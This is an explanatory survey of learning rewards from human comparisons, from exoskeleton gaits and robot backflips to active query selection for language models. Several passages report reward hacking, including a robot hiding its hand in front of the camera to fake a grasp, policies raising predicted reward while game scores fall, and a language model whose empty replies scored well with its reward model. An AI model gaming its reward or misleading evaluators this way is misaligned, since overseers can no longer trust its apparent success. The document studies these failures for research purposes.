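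**Correcting the trajectory.** In coactive feedback, the person suggests a small improvement, not necessarily the best one. Palan and colleagues describe earlier work by Ashesh Jain and colleagues, in which people repeatedly made minor improvements to trajectories a robot proposed. Atalante's wearers could ask for a slightly longer step, for example, and the program recorded the longer step as preferred to the one they had just tried. Thirty trials could yield 30 suggestions as well as 29 comparisons.

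Suggestions sped up learning in the simulations of both Atalante studies, but in the 2020 simulations the program accepted a suggestion only if it was an improvement. A wearer who asks for a longer step has not yet felt it and may dislike it. The 2019 method can therefore give suggestions less weight than comparisons. Neither study had a group of wearers who made no suggestions, so the benefit with real people has not been measured.

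### Running a session

A clip should be long enough to show the consequences of the behaviour and short enough to remember. A lane-change clip that ends before the car has settled into its new lane doesn't show whether it cut someone off. For exoskeletons, Tucker and colleagues let wearers decide when to end each walk. In 2020, they also let wearers repeat a walk before answering. Replaying a video takes less effort than repeating a walk.

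Researchers disagree about what to do when a person has no preference. Tucker and colleagues discarded "no preference" answers in 2020, and the instructions in *Residual Reward Models* discouraged people from giving them. Liu and colleagues recorded each one as two opposite votes to indicate that the options are close. Offering an "about equal" button and modeling it as a separate response usually works better, because discarding the answer loses information and forcing a choice adds noise. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, offering the button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

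A demonstration is worth collecting before asking questions if the person can control the machine well enough to show roughly what they want. One demonstration is a sensible default, since extra ones of poor quality can make the learned reward less accurate. The program can keep the demonstration as an option in later questions until the person prefers something else, which in simulation helped most when the demonstration was poor. If the person can't demonstrate the task, as with a gait in Atalante, the session has to begin with questions.

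An engineer can easily spot some unreliable answers by repeating a few early questions near the end, with the two clips swapped, and checking whether the answers change. Reversals are normal when the clips are similar. In the study by Liu and colleagues, wearers picked the learned setting less often when the random alternative resembled it. But reversals between very different clips suggest that the person has tired, misunderstood the task or changed their mind. The time a person takes is another clue. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), an online study, excluded five of 106 people because they took more than 100 minutes.

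The learned reward also needs testing on new questions, preferably without telling the person that learning has ended. A handful of questions is too few to judge one person's result. In the 2020 Atalante study, one of the six wearers preferred the learned gait in only one of four final comparisons. Someone answering at random would choose it at most once in four comparisons 31% of the time, so it's unclear whether the gait was wrong or the answers were careless. With 12 comparisons, a person answering at random would favour the learned gait ten or more times only about 2% of the time.

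## Training a policy on the learned reward and checking it

Once the program has learned a reward, the car still needs a policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and the engineer has a good model of the car, a planner can search for the trajectory with the highest score. When the reward model is a neural network and the machine's movements are hard to predict, engineers usually use reinforcement learning. But as the policy improves, it reaches situations the person's comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model's scores there may be little better than guesses.

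### Asking while the policy trains

Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by running three processes in parallel:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the rewards that a neural network predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments from the policy's latest runs. A person watches each pair and says which segment is better, that they are equally good, or that they are impossible to compare.
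3. The reward network trains on all the answers so far, and the policy goes on training with the updated rewards.

The segments last one to two seconds. The network gives each step a reward, the program adds these up over each segment, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A) + μ(B) ln P(B)]

If the person picked A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the person called the segments equally good, both are ½. The program discards pairs that the person could not compare. In the earlier lane-change example, the model gave the smooth lane change a 73% chance of being picked, so the answer "smooth" would add 0.31 to the loss and "abrupt" would add 1.31.

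Assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time replaces P(A) with 0.9 P(A) + 0.05. This matters most when an answer contradicts a large difference in the network's scores. Suppose the person rejects a segment that the network scores 5 points higher than the other. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly this answer changes the difference between the two scores, is 0.99 without the allowance for random answers and 0.11 with it, so a single mistaken answer has much less effect.

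Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward networks, usually three, each on a different random sample of the answers. They put the networks' rewards on a common scale and averaged them. They showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. For each network they held back about 37% of the answers to detect overfitting, where a network memorises its training answers instead of learning a general pattern.

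People answered most often at the beginning. A quarter of the comparisons for the simulated robots came from an untrained policy, and the planned rate of questions halved after two million frames of simulation. The simulators normally end a run when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so the researchers removed this feature. Every run was then the same length, which also avoided the problem of the reward's unknown zero point.

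### What the answers achieved

| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched policies trained on the true reward |
| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, with some policies matching or beating training on the game score |
| Backflips by Hopper, a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
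| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, moving on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro, a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the game, but changes of background confused it |

Contractors gave most of the answers in the first two rows. They read a one- or two-sentence description and took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers gave the answers in the last three rows and for two of the robot tasks.

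On all but one of the robot tasks, human answers were between half as useful and equally as useful as a simulated labeller's. They were more useful for teaching a robot called Ant to move forward. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips where Ant stood upright, and this helped it learn. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the policy did better than one trained on the game score with the same kind of algorithm. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

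Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. But these robots existed only in a simulator. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated practice, which a real robot would have to do physically, with repeated falls.

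For comparison, the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI describes the result as much less elegant.

Christiano and colleagues then tested which parts of the method mattered. In one test, a simulated labeller reported each segment's exact total reward instead of comparing segments. On the robot tasks, networks trained to predict comparisons worked much better than networks trained to predict these totals, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, neither version was consistently better. Since the totals contained no human error, the test shows that comparisons can be easier for a network to learn from, whether or not people find them easier to give.

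Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks. The network learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their answering time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length, so the researchers used clips of about that length.

### Getting by with fewer answers

Early questions can waste a person's time. An untrained policy moves at random, and it is hard to say which of two twitching robots is closer to walking. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, had the robot explore on its own before the first question. During this phase it earned a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

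r(s) = ln ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the k-th nearest state to s among those the robot has already visited. The reward is higher when s is far from those states, so the robot's first clips show more varied movement.

Lee and colleagues also trained the policy on old runs. Christiano and colleagues had used only fresh runs, because the rewards attached to old runs go out of date whenever the reward network changes. PEBBLE stores the states and actions from past runs and recalculates their rewards after every update to the reward network.

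With 1,400 answers from a simulated labeller, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three walking or running tasks. A version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward benchmark, even with up to 2,100 answers. On a four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards greatly improved performance, and the exploration phase improved it further.

The researchers also answered questions themselves, and Hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers instead of 900. Nobody rated the two backflips against each other, so this isn't a controlled comparison. In another test, a simulated walker got the highest score under a hand-written reward while using only one leg, but it walked on both legs after 200 human answers.

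Training a robot arm can take far more answers. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, note that earlier work had used up to 50,000 simulated answers for some tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks such as opening doors and closing windows. They reduced the number by starting from a reward network trained on ten other tasks. Opening a drawer has something in common with opening a door, so a reward learned for one is a useful starting point for learning the other.

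Their method, meta-learning, searches for starting weights that can adapt to a new task with little training. For each of the ten old tasks, it tests how well the network predicts preferences after a small update, then adjusts the starting weights to improve those predictions. On a new task, the program returns to these weights whenever new answers arrive and retrains on all the answers so far.

The method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new tasks, using a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE's largest budgets of 50,000. That is still 2,500 answers, and the count excludes the comparisons for the ten old tasks, which the researchers generated from known reward functions.

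In tests with people, the program chose pairs on which its reward networks disagreed, but many of these pairs looked identical, so Hejna and Sadigh added a "skip" button and more random questions. Their method then closed a simulated window, which PEBBLE failed to do. It had less of an advantage in closing a door, because PEBBLE could slam the arm into it, while the new method's reward network had learned from older tasks to favour grasping the handle first.

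They also trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a real Franka Panda arm. When reaching for a target, the arm missed by an average of about 6 centimetres at both test positions, compared with 11 and 13 for PEBBLE. When pushing a block, it missed by 19 and 6 centimetres, compared with 28 and 17. The errors in the first pushing test varied so much between starting positions that the difference there may be due to chance.

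### Training without a reward model

Another approach drops the reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model, in which people judge how far each action falls short of the best one. They use a form of reinforcement learning that favours policies with some variety in their actions. Under this form, an action's shortfall is tied directly to the probability that the ideal policy would take it:

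shortfall = −α ln π\*(a | s)

where π\*(a | s) is the ideal policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and α sets how much variety the policy should have. The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(L(A) − L(B))))

L(A) is the sum of ln π(a | s) over the steps in segment A. The full version gives later steps less weight.

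Suppose segments A and B each have two steps and α is 1. The current policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to A's two actions, and 0.2 and 0.5 to B's. Multiplying each pair gives 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10), or 67%. If the person picks A, training makes A's actions more likely relative to B's.

This method needs no separate round of trial and error. It also removes the uncertainty about the reward's zero point, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation is a special case in which each segment is a single step and both segments start from the same state.

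Hejna and colleagues tested their method on six Meta-World tasks against one that first learns a reward. With 10,000 simulated comparisons and direct readings of the simulator's state, their method did better on five tasks. With camera images, the two were about equal on most tasks. Training from images took 10.2 hours with their method and 16.5 with the other, and their networks had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

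These savings are in computing rather than human effort. The method's advantage was larger when a simulated labeller compared all of the roughly 3.1 million possible pairs of 2,500 segments. The labeller also judged by regret, as the method assumes people do.

A test with 100 or 500 real human answers per dataset gave mixed results. Hejna and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the person's choices, then used it to label many more pairs. On one dataset, their policy scored 109, against 89 and 87 for two methods that used reward models. On another, it scored 48, against 72 and 77. The answers for the second dataset came from one person following rules set in advance, which may not have matched the regret model.

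### Comparisons for robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a large network trained on data from many tasks and often many kinds of robot. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Asking people to compare trajectories for every task would take too long, so recent projects often get comparisons from existing recordings or other models.

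In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model for object-handling tasks. They started with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, and trained it on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Given an instruction and two videos, Robometer predicts which video shows the task done better. For the first video, it also estimates progress at each frame and whether the robot has finished.

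Progress is easy to label in a successful demonstration. Liang and colleagues assume that it rises steadily, so the halfway frame counts as 50% complete. Failed attempts are harder to label because the robot may make progress and then lose it. Comparisons allow the model to learn from these attempts too, and Liang and colleagues create them automatically in three ways:

- **Different results.** Of two attempts at the same task, the better one is the expert demonstration or the one that got further.
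- **Different tasks.** A video of the robot following the instruction beats a video of it doing something else.
- **Rewound video.** A demonstration played forwards beats a version with part of it played backwards, in which the robot appears to undo its work.

On external benchmarks and new recordings from six unfamiliar scenes, Robometer's rewards ranked videos more accurately than those of the leading alternatives, improving rank correlation by 14% on average. Robometer was also 32% better, in relative terms, at telling successful attempts from poorer ones. When used to train real robots, its rewards led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times as high as those from the best alternative in each category.

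Robometer provides strong evidence that comparisons can improve a general measure of whether a robot did its job, but less evidence about learning personal preferences. Its automatic labels don't rank two equally successful ways of handing over a cup, so the model can't learn from them that someone prefers the gentler one.

Other projects use comparisons to train the vision-language-action model itself. *NORA-1.5* (2025) applies direct preference optimisation to pairs of actions, using two measures to decide which action is preferred. One is whether the action brings the goal closer, as estimated by a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of an action. The other is how close the action is to an expert's. Combining the two measures gave better results on two simulated benchmarks than training on demonstrations alone.

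People can also supply preferences by stepping in when a robot goes wrong. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a system that learns from such interventions while the robot is working. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), a vision-language model labels comparisons by how well the images match a written task description. A more reliable labeller labels selected comparisons, and the program uses those labels to correct the model.

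### When the policy works but the reward does not

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the answers at the start of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward network had captured only part of the goal. Such a policy may look successful on a graph of predicted reward, so an engineer has to check the game score or watch the policy play.

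Answers collected throughout training can correct such mistakes, but they can also hide weaknesses in the reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward networks from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new policies from scratch. In three of the nine games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than the originals. They had learned behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the game score fell. During the original training, people could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common.

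McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied these relearning failures more closely in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of questions, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of training, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each resulting reward. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse.

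The likely cause is the choice of clips. A policy that trains for longer between rounds soon runs well, so most comparisons are between two clips of good running. The reward network therefore learns little about how to get from flailing to running, which a new policy needs even though the original policy no longer does.

In a smaller test, a simulated agent earned rewards for staying in one of two connected rooms. The original policies spent most of their time in the correct room, so the comparisons included little from the other one. Some reward networks gave very high scores to places in that other room. Among new policies trained on a single reward network, nearly as many did much worse than the originals as did much better. Every new policy trained on the average score of five networks did at least as well as the original, because a false high score from one network had less effect on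 the average.

Both tests used a simulated labeller and simple tasks, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies may not work on larger problems. Longer training did not clearly make relearning worse in the small room tasks. But the failures matter to anyone who wants to reuse a reward, such as an engineer training a new policy for a car that must tow a trailer. That engineer should test the reward by training several policies from scratch. If only the original policy is needed, the engineer can keep it and discard the reward network.

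### Measuring agreement with a person

Checking how often the reward model predicts a person's answers to new questions is faster than retraining a policy, but it can mislead because training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring behaviour. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. Only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs include that trajectory, so the model's accuracy is 99.8%, but a policy trained on this reward could still learn the worst behaviour. If the test questions come from the same runs as the training questions, they may not include that trajectory at all.

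Muslimani and colleagues measure agreement with the trajectory alignment coefficient, or TAC. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the program checks which trajectory in each pair has the higher total reward. Then

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as tied, and Y is the number that only the person ranks as tied. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

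If the two agree on 12 pairs and disagree on 3, the coefficient is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. If the reward function instead ties two of those 12 pairs, the coefficient falls to 7/√(15 × 13), or 0.50. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it can miss the same errors as accuracy. Muslimani and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting clips from policies trained on different reward functions, which made the behaviour more varied. The coefficient also works for hand-written rewards and can be computed without training a policy.

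Six of the 11 practitioners saw this coefficient while setting weights for Lunar Lander. They did better than the other group at landing on the pad, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and they reported a 30% lower workload.

Muslimani and colleagues then used a smooth version of the coefficient to train reward models:

loss = 1 − average of y tanh(α(R(A) − R(B)))

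Here y is 1 if the person prefers A and −1 if the person prefers B, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. This loss, called Soft-TAC, gives little weight to answers that strongly contradict the reward model's scores. In the earlier example, where the rejected segment scored 5 points higher, the slope is about 0.0002 with α = 1, compared with 0.99 for the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

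| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Standard loss | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

These reward models learned from human judgements. None of the differences between the two losses was statistically significant, and the closest was on Reacher, a simulated arm (p = 0.055). Both losses produced much worse results than the task's own reward. The standard loss also lacked the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used. That allowance reduces the slope to 0.11 in the same example. The results therefore don't show whether Soft-TAC is better than the 2017 version.

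The clearest improvement came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and used them to learn the weight of the reward for moving along the track. Laps averaged 270.7 seconds with the weight of 7.0 learned by Soft-TAC, 277.7 seconds with the 0.5 learned by the standard loss, and 276.0 seconds with the existing reward's 1.0. Soft-TAC also had the fewest unfinished laps, about 1 in tests of 552 cars, compared with 11 for the standard loss and 5 for the existing reward.

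Two further sets of labels, one favouring aggressive driving and the other timid driving, were based on signs such as collisions and leaving the track. Policies trained with Soft-TAC on these labels drove in clearly different styles. The aggressive cars crashed more than cars trained on the existing reward, but did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish in better positions. These tests show that Soft-TAC can handle labels that its reward model cannot fully explain, but not that it learns what passengers want, because the labels were based on measurements of the driving.

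### When the labels are wrong

A coefficient of 1 doesn't rule out errors in how the person judged the clips. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators rewarded it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. An engineer could also look for such failures from a second camera angle, or check whether the object moves with the hand.

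People can also mislead the policy by trying to help. In the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues, the labellers preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the policy repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring. Human labels produced clearly worse results than simulated ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Similar hints had helped in Enduro and with Ant, but an engineer can't assume that rewarding partial progress will work. A warning sign is a policy that keeps repeating a movement that has a high predicted reward but makes no progress on the task.

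Demonstrations guided exploration more reliably. In the same study, they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where policies trained only on comparisons made no progress.

Comparisons can also be used to check finished policies. *R2S-Eval* (2026) has a vision-language model describe two videos of robots, compare the descriptions under the same criteria and pick the better performance. The Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a ranking of policies. This method can compare many more runs than a person could watch, but a model given only one camera view could mistake the same false grasp for a real one. A person still needs to check some of the videos, along with physical measurements such as whether the object left the table.

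## Testing whether chosen queries beat random ones

Active query selection reduces the number of answers a program needs when the reward has only a few feature weights, as the driving and robot-arm simulations showed. The case for it is weaker when the reward model is a neural network. The program then has no exact posterior, so it must estimate its uncertainty, and it spends computing time scoring pairs that it never shows. Choosing pairs at random takes almost no computation and doesn't depend on an estimate that could be wrong.

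### The random-query test of 2017

In the 2017 experiments, choosing queries by disagreement among the reward networks worked worse than random choice on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues measured disagreement as the variance in the networks' predictions of which segment the person would prefer. If three networks give segment A probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.11. If all three give 0.5, as they do when the segments are identical, the variance is zero. Unlike volume removal, this rule therefore does not favour identical pairs.

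Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and suggested that a program should ideally estimate the value of the information in each answer. In a 2019 Oxford master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke tried to explain the mixed results. Clarke notes that Ibarz and colleagues had already left query selection out of their 2018 Atari system.

### Seven possible explanations

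Clarke began with CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task. A simulated labeller answered the queries, and Clarke counted how many answers the program needed before its policy solved the task. At first, chosen and random queries did about equally well. Clarke then tested seven possible reasons for this.

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program keeps training an old reward model | Start a new one after each batch of answers | Chosen and random queries both improved |
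| Batches are too large | Choose one query at a time instead of ten | Chosen queries improved |
| The selection rule is wrong | Try four rules | None clearly beat random |
| The method of estimating uncertainty is wrong | Replace the ensemble with one network that has random parts switched off | No clear difference |
| The uncertainty estimates are poor | Add 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 | Random queries got worse, chosen ones did not |
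| The task is too easy | Compare easy and harder tasks | Chosen queries won only on a harder task |
| Informative clips are too rare | Make rewards rarer | Chosen queries still won, but rarer rewards could defeat them |

The result for batches matches what Bıyık and Sadigh found in driving, where the highest-scoring queries tended to be near copies of each other. The first batch in the 2017 experiments contained up to 500 comparisons. But even with smaller batches and fresh reward models, chosen queries did not beat random ones in CartPole.

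CartPole may be too easy for chosen queries to show an advantage. The program needed only about 30 answers, and Clarke cites earlier work on classifying images in which chosen examples had no clear advantage until the classifier had about 50. In the test with copied pairs, the copies should have lowered the average information gain that the program estimated for its pool, but the estimate rose from 0.06 to 0.16. The estimates were good enough to keep the program from asking the same question repeatedly, but they were not reliable.

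Clarke next used a grid of 16 cells, in which the policy had to reach a goal. When the policy moved at random, 17% of its clips earned the reward, so random queries easily found useful clips, and in a single run chosen queries had no advantage. Clarke then added a lava cell with a penalty. With the lava cell, 95% of clips had a total reward of zero, about 4% had a penalty and only 1% had a reward. Averaged over three runs, choosing queries one at a time took fewer answers than choosing them at random.

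This may be because only about one random pair in ten on the lava grid includes a clip with any reward or penalty. If the program scores ten times as many pairs as it will show, it has roughly enough of these pairs to fill the batch. However, Clarke also shortened the clips to a single step for this test, so the lava was not the only change.

Clarke concluded that selecting queries helps only if the task needs enough answers for the uncertainty estimates to become useful and the policy produces informative clips often enough for some to enter the pool. The second condition is hard to meet because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of clips, so the program can score only a sample of the pairs. If a policy in a racing game almost never passes another car, a random sample may contain no overtaking for the selection rule to choose.

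This could explain why selection helped on some of the 2017 tasks and hurt on others. But Clarke did not rerun those tasks, and the evidence comes from two very small environments.

### Two opposite results on language models

For a language model, the person compares two responses to the same prompt. The model can easily write many candidates, so the program always has a pool to choose from. Two groups tested whether choosing carefully from this pool was worthwhile. Oh, Lee and colleagues (*Random Is Hard to Beat*, 2026) found little or no benefit. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) matched the result of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000.

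| | Oh and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Four, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | One, with 9 billion parameters |
| Training method | Online DPO | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
| Training prompts | 10,000 per task | 200,000 |
| Source of labels | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 | A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Pairs chosen | Largest predicted reward gap, on prompts with the least predictable responses | Most disagreement among 100 small reward networks |
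| Main comparison | Random pairs, with the same training and number of labels | Training on labels collected in advance |
| Result | Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 cases | A gain of more than tenfold in labels |

In online DPO, the model writes new responses throughout training instead of learning from a fixed set. The 27 cases in the first column are combinations of task, model and labeller, and each average covers three runs. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. With GPT-5 as the labeller, the 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 54.7% after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on chosen ones. Choosing the pairs also increased the time for each round of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181.

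Training on chosen pairs sometimes prevented severe losses of ability, but not reliably. On the harmlessness task, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 points on standard tests of ability when it trained on random pairs labelled by Beaver, a reward model for safety. The average loss was that large because training wrecked the model in some runs. Gemma lost nothing when it trained on chosen pairs. On the instruction-following task, however, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with chosen pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

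Win rates can hide this kind of damage. In one run, Gemma's responses shrank from about 206 characters, and by step 500 it returned an empty response to all 16 sample prompts. Meanwhile, its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and it did not directly measure uncertainty about the reward. Unpredictable wording doesn't mean the preference is uncertain, since a model can phrase the same good answer in many ways. A large predicted gap often means the program already gives one response a high probability of being preferred. The study is good evidence against this method on models of this size, but weaker evidence against selection by information gain.

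### What produced the tenfold gain

Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

1. **Offline.** The starting model writes all the responses. Training begins after the simulator has labelled them.
2. **Periodic.** After every 25,600 labels, the latest model writes the next responses, and training starts again on all the labels so far.
3. **Online.** The reward model and the language model both update after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses and the program picks two at random.
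4. **Online with selection.** The program instead picks the two responses, out of the 16, on which the reward networks disagree most.

The tenfold figure comes from comparing the fourth procedure with the first, so it combines the effects of online training and selection. Comparing the third with the fourth comes closest to isolating the effect of selection. Asghari and colleagues plot both and conclude that online training and selection each bring very large gains, but they do not state how many labels selection saves by itself.

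Online training also needed a repair. After each comparison, the program adjusts the language model using a signal:

signal = P(response preferred to the other) − ½ + ε

The reward model supplies the probability, and ε is a small positive number that makes every signal slightly more favourable. Adding ε is unrelated to how queries are chosen. Without it, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the model avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

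The selection rule is close to the one from 2017, but it uses 100 small networks instead of about three. The small networks share one large language model that reads the text, so together they add less than 5% to its parameters. In one example, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The rule gives a low score to a pair of responses that both call it positive, and a high score to a pair where one says "positive" and the other "Neutral".

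A reward model trained on human feedback answered these queries in place of people. It used the Bradley–Terry model to turn its rewards for the two options into a choice. The learning program assumed the same formula, an advantage it would also have with simulated labellers in robotics. The reward model also scored the finished models, so one that had learned to exploit the reward model's quirks would have looked successful.

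Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, in which one million labels would do the work of a billion. They fitted a curve to each procedure's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold figure comes from extending the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data. A small error in b would change that projection greatly.

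### Learning the reward and training the model

The best pairs for learning a reward may be poor ones for training a language model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models respond to each prompt. A selection rule picked two responses, and a large language model scored them to decide which was better. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

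| Pair chosen | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two probably strong responses, by Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Two probably strong responses, by confidence limits | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| A probably strong response and a probably weak one | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
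| One response from a large model and one from a small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Each gain is the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The language-model column averages four tests. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as noise if they are below 0.008 in that column or below 0.02 for the reward model.

Three standard selection rules did worse than random choice for training the language model. Two were designed to find the best response, so they often paired two strong ones. DPO trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other, and the model learns little when the two are nearly equal. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large gap in quality produced a better model than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 chosen pairs, to match the results from the full original dataset.

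The rule in the last row of the table complicates the case for active selection. It always pairs a response from a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model of 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It needs no labels, yet it had the highest average for the language model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the gap in quality between the responses rather than from learning the labeller's preferences. However, the rule did badly for the reward model and lost much of its advantage under two alternatives to DPO. Random pairs did well under those alternatives, but only with large datasets.

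Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about near ties instead. Their aim is a reward model that puts every pair in the right order. For each pair, the program estimates the reward gap and a margin of error, then chooses the pair with the highest

score = margin of error − |estimated gap|

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 and a margin of 2. The gap lies between 1 and 5, so it is already clear which response is better, and the score is −1. Another pair has an estimated gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5. Its gap lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so either response could be better, and the score is 0.3. The program selects this second pair even though its margin is smaller.

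The saving can be large in theory. If 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons have a gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1, a rule based only on the margin of error spreads its questions almost evenly, although only the near tie needs many. Without constants and logarithms, Zhao and Jun's formulas give 10,000 labels for that rule and 200 for theirs.

They also tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. They kept a Gemma 2 model fixed and learned only a weighted sum of the features it extracted from the text. Over 50 runs, rewards learned with their rule consistently predicted held-out preferences better than those learned with random choice or four other rules. A rule that chose queries without using the answers did well early and then stalled, while one based only on the estimated gap started slowly and caught up. When the learned rewards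 were used to pick the best of eight responses, two larger reward models also scored the new rule's picks higher on average, although some of the differences could be zero.

This is consistent with the finding that language models train better on pairs with large gaps between the responses. Near ties help to complete a ranking, but misordering two almost equal responses does the user little harm. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it. People may also find near ties hard to judge, and a dataset of already collected answers doesn't show how much effort that takes.

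A poor rule for choosing queries can do worse than random selection. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses methods that favour responses whose reward might turn out to be high. In one example, one response is worth 1 and two are worth 0. Because it is uncertain how the two poor responses compare with the good one, the program keeps selecting them, but it compares them only with each other, which doesn't resolve the uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that one such method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck this way for an exponentially long time. Random pairs would soon include the good response.

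### When selection earns its cost

The number of unknowns matters mainly because it affects the uncertainty estimates. A program learning five feature weights can sample the posterior well from the first answer, but one learning a neural network relies on an ensemble that may be unreliable for the first few dozen answers, and an easy task may be finished by then. Zhao and Jun avoided much of this problem by learning only a weighted sum on top of a fixed network, which is close to the usual setting in robotics. Asghari and colleagues had 100 networks and thousands of labels to improve their estimates.

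The candidate responses also have to differ. Oh et al. and Melikidze et al. both looked for large gaps in quality, with opposite results. Oh et al. chose among responses from a single model and judged the gap by that model's own probabilities. Melikidze et al. chose among responses from 30 models of very different sizes and estimated quality with a separate ensemble. No experiment has varied these two factors separately, but the wider range of candidates probably accounts for much of the difference.

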